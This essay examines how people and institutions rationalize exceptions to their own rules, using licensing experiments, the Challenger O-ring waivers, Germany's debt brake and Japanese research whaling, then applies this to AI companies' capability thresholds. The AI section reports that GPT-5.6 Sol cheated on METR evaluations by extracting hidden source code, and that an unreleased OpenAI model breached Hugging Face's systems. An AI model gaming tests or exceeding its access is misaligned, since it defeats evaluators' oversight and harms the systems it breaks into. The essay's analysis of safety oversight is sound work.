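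In *Justification and Indulgence*, Ran Kivetz and Yuhuang Zheng had people do real work, such as picking out letters on a computer screen, and then make real choices, for example between gourmet chocolates and batteries. People who had worked harder were more inclined to indulge. Spotting letters gives a person no reason to eat chocolate, except that she can say she has earned it. Tired people may also simply want chocolate more, but the effects were stronger among people who generally feel guilty about indulging and so most need an excuse. One would expect this if the work served as a license, and a plain appetite for sugar would not obviously produce it.

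It also suggests that people who take their rules seriously are the most susceptible to convenient reasons, since someone with no qualms about chocolate doesn't need a reason to eat it.

### Rules that belonged to somebody else

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the rule. Participants learned which roll counted or which account was empty, and made one decision a few minutes later. They had not adopted the rule to protect themselves, and most would never face the same decision again. A student who reports a six from the second roll when only the first counts therefore has little reason to fear what the exception will do to her later choices. That fear is the main restraint on making exceptions to a personal rule, so the experiments could exaggerate how freely people reclassify cases under rules of their own.

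The experiments could also understate how much people bend categories to fit their wishes. The sums were mostly a few dollars, and some of the purchases were imaginary, so participants had little reason to work at an excuse. People also know their own rules, including the unwritten exceptions they have allowed, better than they know an experimenter's. And the wedding guest had known about the toast since the invitation came, while participants had only a few minutes to think of a distinction.

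There is less evidence on vague wording than on doubtful facts, which Hsee varied. In 2018 Constantine Boussalis, Yuval Feldman and Henry Smith varied the wording by asking people to edit a document under either general or detailed instructions. People given detailed instructions edited better. But the detail may have helped only by telling them what to do, rather than by limiting what they could get away with.

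A more direct test would recruit people who already want to limit something, perhaps their drinking or spending. Researchers would randomly assign half to write a precise rule and half to write a loose one that is equally strict when read fairly, then follow both groups for some months. They would record what people did and whether people thought they had kept their rule. Strangers would classify the same occasions without knowing whose they were.

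The record of conduct matters most. Suppose people with the precise rule drank too much on 30 evenings in 100 and admitted it each time, while people with the loose rule also drank too much on 30 but admitted it on only 10. Vagueness would then have changed how people described their drinking but not how often they drank too much, and the precise rule would have produced an accurate record of failures, and perhaps a good deal of guilt, but no more restraint. If vague boundaries do invite exceptions, the group with the loose rule should drink too much on more than 30 evenings.

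## How institutions reclassify cases under their own rules

Institutions, unlike the participants in these experiments, often operate for years under rules they made themselves. The German parliament limited its own borrowing in 2009 for much the same reason that a person limits her drinking. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* described such a limit as a commitment that narrows parliament's choices now to protect its freedom to choose later. NASA wrote rules about which faults should stop a launch. Japan joined a whaling treaty that lets each government issue its own permits for research whaling. In each case, officials later had to apply the rule when a lenient answer would have suited them.

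### From one person to many

Officials succeed one another somewhat as a person's successive selves do, and each can leave the harm from an exception to the next. They may also have less reason to resist making one. The woman choosing between 60 and 100 gained 10 by giving in, but stood to lose 10.99 if this ruined her later restraint. Suppose an official faces the same five choices but expects to leave office soon, and so gives the later ones half the weight the woman did. The official stands to lose about 5.50, so she takes the 60 even if she is certain that restraint will then collapse. Fear of setting a precedent would stop her only if the series had at least sixteen choices.

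On the other hand, an institution usually includes people who don't share the official's wish. A person can't punish their earlier self, but a new minister can publish her predecessor's files, and an opposition party can go to court. Institutions also keep written records, which make a lapse harder to forget, though a decision can stay on file long after everyone has forgotten the reasons for it.

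The comparison between a person and an institution is weakest on motive. The wedding guest who wanted the champagne also judged whether his rule covered it. In an institution, one person may want a launch, another may assess the fault, and a third may approve the assessment without seeing the evidence. The first person's wish can affect the result even if nobody deceives himself, for instance if he decides how long the second has to study the fault.

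### Challenger and the O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and the designers had not expected hot gas to touch either. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the damage to the rings flight by flight.

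| Flight | What inspectors found afterward | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because the predicted maximum was 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings and heated a secondary ring | Judged it "not desirable but is acceptable" |
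| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup had eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |
| October 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in two joints | Did not mention it at the top-level review before the next flight |

NASA's rules required systems like the joints in the space shuttle's boosters to survive a single failure. In 1980 the agency rated the joint "1R", meaning that its complete failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. Tests showed, however, that the metal parts bent away from each other as pressure rose, so the backup sealing ring might not seal. In December 1982 the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, changed the rating to "1", meaning that the joint had no backup. The joint no longer met the requirement, and in March 1983 NASA headquarters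 waived it, a week before the shuttle's sixth flight. According to interviews with two NASA managers, the purpose was to let that flight go ahead. The official who signed the waiver denied any connection to the flight.

The waiver was at least a written, signed exception. But managers who had accepted on paper that the joint lacked a dependable backup kept relying on the backup. Several tracking documents still listed the joint as 1R long afterward, and in February 1985 a top-level review accepted the latest damage partly because of "redundancy".

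The launch constraint of July 1985 was supposed to hold until engineers had solved the problem or could show that it would not recur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, had imposed it and could also waive it. He told the commission that a constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". Once a shuttle had returned safely with some kind of damage, that damage became part of the experience base, much as the woman judged each month's restaurant bills by the last month's.

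The measurements fit that comparison only partly. In the type of joint that failed on Challenger, erosion never again went as deep as in 1981, but damage became more frequent and managers accepted more forms of it. When the nozzle ring eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum, managers treated it as a different kind of case. They concluded that the ring could never have sealed, that a low-pressure leak test had missed the problem, and that a higher-pressure test would catch any other such rings. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it should be suspect for the other joints too.

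Even the safety margin depended on which figures managers compared. Mulloy told the commission that rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inches missing, and that the worst loss in the crucial type of joint had been 0.053 inches, a margin of well over two to one. But earlier reviews had compared a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches with a tested limit of 0.095 inches, a margin of less than 6 percent.

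### Drift or misconduct

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade in the archives for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She planned to test whether the launch was a case of misconduct, which she defined as requiring rule violations, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Instead, according to Psych Safety's summary, she found that nobody had broken the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. Her explanation was the "normalization of deviance", in which departures from a norm gradually become the norm. In the case of the O-rings, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers applied fixes, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

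The Rogers Commission had judged the managers more harshly. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission concluded that managers there and at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The sociologist Charles Perrow later objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture played down managers' power over engineers.

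Some evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody broke a rule. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and officials at that level apparently did not know about this one. In December 1985, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell wrote a memo asking for the O-ring problem to be closed, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy said was an error.

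None of this shows that anyone expected the shuttle to be lost, and Vaughan's account is convincing on that point. It also explains how sincere people could approve one flight after another. But sincere people can still reason toward the conclusion they want, and the managers had a schedule to keep. Some engineers who knew the joint disagreed with them. Leon Ray at Marshall had called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" in 1977, and Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol warned in July 1985 that a failure could kill people. These engineers may have disagreed because they understood the joint better, so their disagreement alone doesn't prove that the schedule distorted anyone's judgment.

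On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because of the cold. The managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. Including the other flights would have shown damage on three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above, and on all four at 63 degrees or below. The joint temperature at launch was 31 degrees. Boisjoly believed the cold was dangerous but had no figures to prove it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) pointed out that the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, which reversed the usual burden of proof.

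NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights where that part could be seen. Managers treated this mainly as a maintenance problem, since workers had to replace damaged tiles between flights anyway. When a large piece came off in October 2002, they gave the incident a lower classification than earlier ones. NASA had made the same mistake before the loss of Challenger in 1986, and repeated it despite having a detailed public account of it and changing many procedures in response.

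### How one exemption eases the next

The O-ring decisions resemble what people usually call a slippery slope. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines the term broadly, as any case in which a decision that someone finds appealing makes it materially more likely that others will take a later one that she opposes. Unlike a woman on a diet, who asks whether she herself will keep to a distinction tomorrow, a legislator has to ask whether other people will, including some who never wanted the distinction. Being able to draw a sensible line between the first decision and the later one is therefore little protection.

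Volokh, a law professor, describes several ways the first decision can lead to the next. One is that people treat the existence of a decision as evidence that it was right. This is often reasonable, because nobody has time to check everything. A NASA official reviewing a flight could assume that earlier reviewers had examined the O-rings carefully. But if those reviewers had made the same assumption, many approvals might be based on very little examination.

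People also remember a decision better than its limits. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed police to obtain lists of dialed telephone numbers without a warrant, partly because callers know the telephone company records those numbers. More than twenty years later, many Americans cited the case when arguing over internet tracking, but people no longer discussed that reason, which did not apply to the internet. Similarly, Marshall's managers believed the secondary O-ring would work unless the parts of a joint fitted unusually badly, but they left this qualification out of the official list of critical parts.

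People can also draw the wrong lesson from a good outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that every shuttle launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.96^24, or about 38 percent. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's twenty-fifth, so the safe returns before it were weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. Yet managers took each return as another reason to approve the next launch.

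Volokh also argues that people pay little attention to small changes. If a judge extends a vague rule slightly, colleagues tend to defer to her, and a later judge will examine a group of similar precedents less skeptically than a precedent that stands apart. The available options also affect what people prefer. He cites an experiment in which people chose equally between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, but preferred the mid-priced camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one when a third, expensive camera was available. Similarly, an exemption that looked extreme can start to look moderate once a smaller one is in place.

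When exceptions accumulate, people may stop seeing the rule as a rule. Volokh thinks the first exception rarely has this effect, because people can remember a rule with one exception, but each additional exception makes the effect more likely. He therefore suggests presuming against new exceptions unless there is a strong enough reason to make one. His argument relies largely on hypothetical cases, and he did not look closely at administrative agencies such as NASA. He accepts that a first step sometimes makes the next less likely, and that fear of a slippery slope can stop people from adopting a good policy.

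### Germany's debt brake

Germany's "debt brake" limits the federal government's borrowing to 0.35 percent of gross domestic product, adjusted for the business cycle. Parliament may exceed the limit after a natural disaster or in an "unusual emergency situation" that is beyond the government's control and substantially harms public finances. To do so, it must win the approval of a majority of all its members and adopt a repayment plan.

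Germany's parliament first declared an emergency in March 2020 because of COVID-19. For 2021 it authorized about 240 billion euros of borrowing, including 60 billion that it added that spring. The government turned out not to need the additional 60 billion, and in early 2022 parliament retroactively changed the 2021 budget to move it into an existing climate fund for use in later years. The government argued that the pandemic had caused companies to cancel investments, and that money for clean energy and efficient buildings would help the economy recover.

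This was reclassification by kind. The pandemic was a real emergency, and public investment can help an economy recover, so the argument had some force. It also allowed the government to pay for policies it wanted anyway. If the fund had spent 20 billion in each of three later years, none of that spending would have counted toward those years' borrowing limits, because the whole 60 billion was already in the accounts for 2021, when parliament had suspended the limit.

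In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the transfer void, after 197 opposition members of parliament had challenged it. The court's press release, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023), lists three grounds, each sufficient on its own. Two were that parliament had adopted the change after the budget year was over, and that it had separated the emergency from the year in which the government would use the money. The judges reasoned that allowing this separation would let a government borrow more than it needed during a crisis and save the rest for ordinary years.

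On the remaining ground, which concerned the classification itself, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the emergency was real but held that parliament had not adequately shown how the spending was connected to it. The climate fund dated from 2010, so its programs were older than the pandemic. Parliament had not explained why the 60 billion it had considered necessary in April was still unspent, or what earlier payments into the fund had achieved. The judges wrote that borrowing for general policy is unconstitutional if parliament does it only to take advantage of the suspended borrowing limit.

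They also required parliament to give more detailed reasons for borrowing again the longer a crisis lasts and the more it has already borrowed under the exception.

The government had also argued that it needed the money to meet its commitments to others. This resembles another of Volokh's mechanisms, in which a decision creates a group with an interest in extending it. The judges did not accept such commitments as a justification.

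The ruling still left parliament considerable freedom. The judges ask only whether parliament's reasons for emergency borrowing are plausible and tenable, not whether the borrowing was necessary or whether parliament could have raised taxes instead. Parliament soon used the clause again, for 2023. Members of the Christian Democrats had brought the case, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the party, argued in *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023* that returning to the debt brake would leave more room to borrow in the next crisis.

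In March 2025 Germany's parliament amended the constitution so that defense and some other security spending above 1 percent of gross domestic product no longer counts toward the borrowing limit. It also created a separate 500 billion euro fund for infrastructure and climate projects, outside the limit, with 100 billion of it going to the same climate fund. Because parliament revised the rule, nobody had to pretend that the spending met the old one. The amendment required two-thirds majorities in both chambers, which the emergency clause does not.

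A revision can still be convenient. The Christian Democrats had campaigned to keep the debt brake, then backed the amendment after winning the election in February. The outgoing parliament passed it because its supporters would have lacked a two-thirds majority in the new one. The amendment also created a new boundary to argue about, because its exemption covers civil defense, intelligence services and the protection of computer systems. A future government may want to describe a road or a data center as a security project.

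### Whaling for research

The international whaling convention of 1946 allows any member government to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Each government sets the number of whales and the conditions for its own permits (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014). This exemption became much more important in the 1980s, when the convention's members suspended commercial whaling. Japan began a research hunt in the Antarctic soon afterward and a larger one, called JARPA II, in 2005. The convention lets governments use whales killed for research, and Japan sold the meat.

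Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010 over Japan's Antarctic whaling program, JARPA II. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges accepted that the program could count as scientific research and asked whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. This test is objective, so they did not have to decide what Japanese officials privately wanted. Under it, an exception can be genuine even if the motives behind it were mixed.

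Japan's Antarctic whaling program failed the test partly because the International Court of Justice found little analysis behind the number of whales it planned to kill. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014), the judges also criticized its open-ended schedule, limited scientific output and lack of cooperation with other research programs. Japan had planned to take about 850 minke whales each season but took only 103 in 2012–13, and it did not redesign the program to suit the smaller sample. If the research had needed 850 whales, such a shortfall should have been a serious problem.

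Japan complied with the order to stop JARPA II and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In 2015 it returned with a new research program and a target of 333 minke whales a year. An expert panel of the International Whaling Commission, which administers the convention, found that Japan had not shown it needed to kill whales for this research. The same year, Japan told the United Nations that it would no longer accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in disputes over living resources of the sea. In 2019 it left the convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

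The judgment ended JARPA II, but in explaining what was wrong with the program, the judges also showed Japan what a better-defended one would need. Japan could also withdraw from the international court's jurisdiction, which the German government cannot do with its constitutional court. When Japan left the convention, it was no longer bound by the rule and no longer needed to call its whaling research.

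### Who has to justify the exception

These cases are well known because they ended in a disaster or a lawsuit, so they can't show how often institutions bend their rules. They do suggest why some institutions find it harder than others to do so. The most important difference may be who has to give reasons as exceptions accumulate. Germany's parliament now has to explain more each time it uses the emergency clause, while worried engineers at NASA had to prove more after each safe return.

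It also matters whether anyone can object without depending on the people who want the exception. A quarter of the members of the German parliament can bring a case, so an opposition party can do so without the government's consent. NASA had safety staff, but investigators found after both the Challenger and Columbia accidents that they lacked independence. The Rogers Commission reported that nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference the night before Challenger's launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that requiring signatures from everyone responsible at launch reviews in effect made no one accountable.

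Written records help if someone has to read them together. NASA recorded the O-ring damage in detail, but engineers mostly examined one incident at a time. Germany's constitutional court requires parliament to declare an emergency separately for each year. Each exemption therefore expires, but parliament must still explain what its earlier emergency spending achieved.

Even a good outside check can be too slow. The German opposition filed its case in April 2022 and waited nineteen months for a judgment, and the court refused to freeze the money in the meantime. The judges were still able to cut the fund by 60 billion euros and leave the government to find the money elsewhere. But the engineers who objected to Challenger's launch had only one evening to argue against it, and no later ruling could have undone the decision.

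## Why AI capability thresholds may be especially exposed

On the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers had to prove to managers who wanted the shuttle to fly that it was dangerous. AI companies face a similar decision whenever they finish a powerful model, and several have written rules for it in advance. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, state which dangerous abilities a developer of advanced AI models will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar.

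### If-then commitments

The core of a framework is an if-then commitment that the developer will have stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a known biological weapon, the developer might need filters that block such requests and security that prevents theft of the model. The developer can put off expensive precautions until a model is dangerous enough to need them, and it decides what they will be before it has a finished model ready to sell.

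Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its policy would act as "an internal forcing function", making safeguards a requirement for launching a model. People adopt personal rules for much the same reason. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks by law, but developers still largely write their own thresholds and judge whether their models have reached them.

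OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model rated High needs safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI may therefore have to add filters and delay release if it rates a model High, but it could have to abandon the model if the rating is Critical.

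### "Many", "hardened" and "novel"

The table gives the key words of OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds, with the vague words in italics. A model reaches a threshold if it has either of the two abilities listed for it.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against "*reasonably hardened* targets" | How well defended a target has to be |
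| High | Automate the discovery and use of "*operationally relevant* vulnerabilities" | Which flaws matter in practice |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "*many hardened* real-world *critical* systems", with no human help | How many systems, how well defended and how important |
| Critical | Carry out "end-to-end *novel* strategies for cyberattacks against *hardened* targets", given only a general goal | How far an attack must differ from earlier ones |

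"Many" is vague in the same way as "child" in the sorites paradox. "Hardened" is also a matter of degree. The High threshold's "reasonably hardened" presumably means something weaker, but OpenAI does not specify where either begins. The doubt about "novel" is one of kind, because an attack that combines three familiar tricks in an unfamiliar order could be classed as a new strategy or an old one.

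OpenAI had an excuse for this wording, since in 2025 it was describing models that nobody had built. Replacing "many" with "ten systems" would have been precise but would not have created a bright line, because a model that could break into nine would be about as dangerous.

Some critics wanted finer distinctions. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, also had Low and Medium levels, and OpenAI committed to deploying only models that it scored "medium" or below after safeguards. It removed the two lower levels in 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objected that these levels had helped people think about the relative danger of different models. A scale with more levels makes a gradual rise easier to see, but it also gives people more boundaries to argue about.

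### Three separate judgments

A company applying a threshold has to decide what the threshold's wording means, what the tests show about the model, and whether its safeguards are good enough. Getting one of these right does not help much if another is wrong.

Anthropic's policy in February 2026 set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, which might speed up progress by much less. Anthropic (2026) explained in its record of policy changes that it meant the first, and it corrected the text in April. This removed the ambiguity, but the rate of progress is still hard to measure.

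Even if a threshold were worded exactly, the tests for it would still be open to doubt. OpenAI starts with automated tests that it says measure "proxies" for the dangerous ability. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, then reviews the scores along with any other evidence and makes a "holistic judgment".

In June 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer, and the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

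| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. It is this wide partly because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. More data would narrow each interval but would not show which row to use. Stealing an answer takes some skill at getting past a weak barrier, but it is not evidence that the model can do the task.

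METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That inference is sensible, but OpenAI supplied the scores and had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reported it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, and warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

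Anthropic described a similar problem in biology, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is easier than making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

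The last judgment is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as OpenAI's framework requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary on the 2025 version, says the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Suppose a filter blocks 99 dangerous requests in 100. Someone who can make a thousand attempts will get about ten answers, and whether the filter is sufficient depends on what that person could do with them. A company can honestly classify a model as dangerous and then judge the filter too generously.

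### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It has revised the policy eight times.

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if it cannot put the required safeguards in place before the next level |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Lengthens the interval between tests from three months to six and widens an escape clause about competitors |
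| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated AI research into two levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the thieves its security must stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment and replaces the two AI research thresholds with one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gives the trust that helps govern the company more power over outside review |
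| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Still the current version on December 2, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026) |

When Anthropic released version 2.0, it also listed the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that none of this had made its models materially less safe, and one lesson it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility.

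Critics objected to that flexibility. One of them, quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of version 2.0, complained that employees would now design tests "on the fly" and that the decision would fall to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release. Another participant replied that the old version had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below the threshold.

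Version 3.0 was a much larger change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund report two reasons for dropping the implied promise to pause. First, if Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued, less careful companies might take the lead. Second, the old policy had given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. It is unusual for a company to say that its own rule gave it a reason to misclassify cases.

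Anthropic has replaced its old promises with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards, but moved security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states into the recommendations. It also publishes regular reports on the risk from its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to favor it on balance, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. They also warned that other developers might cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own frameworks, and that the company would still be "grading its own homework".

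These were open rule revisions, and anyone can use Anthropic's public log to compare the current version with the 2023 version. But a revision can still come at a convenient time. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model was below the threshold at which AI could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, while admitting that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Fourteen days later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

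This does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. Companies also learn what is wrong with a threshold by getting close to it, so an honest revision would often come at the same time as a self-serving one.

### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes an exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

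OpenAI's exception rests on the reasoning that strict safeguards at one company achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Because OpenAI wrote the exception down beforehand and promised to announce any use of it, it is less open to abuse than an excuse invented on launch day. The exception applies to the safeguards and does not change the model's classification.

The clause's limits are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 10 on some scale of strictness and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could then go down to 5. A rival with the same clause could not respond by going lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stricter than its own. Two companies that both follow the clause should therefore not end up in an endless race, but the least careful developer's safeguards determine how low the others may go. OpenAI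 also judges for itself whether the overall risk has increased "meaningfully".

### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that capability thresholds are especially exposed to rationalized exceptions has five premises:

1. The words of the threshold are vague.
2. The tests measure proxies for the dangerous ability.
3. The company that judges the result gains from releasing the model.
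4. Each model is only slightly more capable than the last.
5. The company finds out late, or never, that it judged wrongly.

If all five are true, a company will tend to keep classifying its models as below a threshold after an impartial judge would have stopped doing so.

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are vague, but this matters only for models near the boundary, and thresholds can be more exact. For example, a model can reach Critical in self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the acceleration has to last for several months before it counts, so a company waiting for that evidence would be running the dangerous model the whole time.

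The companies themselves concede that the tests are proxies. OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users will later find better techniques. A test that misses those abilities makes the model look safer than it is. Other errors can make a model look more dangerous than it is, since it may do well on a test because its training data contained the answers.

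AI companies also have a stake in releasing their models. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations and makes the final decision, though the board may reverse it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined how strongly each provision binds the company and concluded that the framework requests evaluations of a few risks but requires none. In August 2026 OpenAI disputed a newspaper report that it had disbanded the team responsible for this work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). But an interest in release is not evidence that any particular decision was biased, and companies also have reasons to be cautious, since a disaster would be ruinous and some employees joined to prevent one.

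The premise about small steps is the weakest. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into practice systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. Those scores are too far apart to honestly call about the same. Large jumps make it harder to drift past a threshold unnoticed, but they also raise the chance of passing one between tests.

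Developers and evaluators still sometimes reason step by step from one model to the next. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model derived from one it has already placed below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. METR relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol not being far beyond the best existing models. Each inference is reasonable by itself, but if evaluators cleared a long series of models this way, each because it was close to the one before, they would be repeating the sorites argument.

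How soon evidence of a mistake arrives depends on the danger. A terrorist might not use a model's advice for years, and he might not succeed even then. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a year without such harm proves little, as did 24 safe shuttle flights. But a company that delays a release notices the lost sales at once. Evidence of danger can arrive much faster in cybersecurity than in terrorism, because an attack on a computer either works or fails. After an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI tightened its safety practices within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

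The argument is therefore strongest for biological weapons, where the tests are poor and feedback is slow, and weaker for cybersecurity. NASA's managers judged the O-rings under similar conditions, so the claim that AI thresholds are especially exposed needs some defense. The main difference is that AI companies must predict what strangers will do with a model, including strangers who have not yet thought of trying.

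### If doubt counts as crossing

The conclusion could be false even if all five premises are true, because it also depends on what a company must do when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a policy requires a rule-out, meaning a finding that the model is below the threshold, before the company can go without stronger safeguards, the company must treat an uncertain case as a crossing. A vague boundary then makes it adopt those safeguards sooner.

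Suppose a test scored dangerous capability with a margin of error of 20 points either way, and the threshold was 100. A company that adds safeguards only when it has proof that a model has crossed the threshold will wait until the model scores 120, while a company that adds them unless it can rule out a crossing will act at 80. If the margin of error grows to 30 points, the first company will wait until 130 and the second will act at 70.

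Under a rule-out, a company that wants to avoid the safeguards can still understate its doubt. If it persuades itself that its uncertainty is 5 points rather than 20, it will act at 95 instead of 80. But it can't delay past 100 unless it also misreads the score. A company that waits for proof has no such limit, because it can keep exaggerating its doubt. So a rule-out helps even when the judge is somewhat biased.

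There is evidence that treating doubt as crossing a threshold works in practice. When Anthropic was unsure whether models had passed its thresholds, it took what it called a precautionary approach and added the safeguards, including those it activated for biological and chemical risks in May 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. The section of OpenAI's framework on threshold decisions does not state that doubt counts as crossing, so this caution went beyond the written rule. But Anthropic also reported that its safeguards had come at a reasonable cost, which would have made caution easier.

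On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not meet them. This caution took considerable time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, prompted partly by the Hugging Face breach, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

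OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. This is strong evidence against the view that companies will always find a reason to classify their models below a threshold. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, 25 days after it was first unable to rule out the danger.

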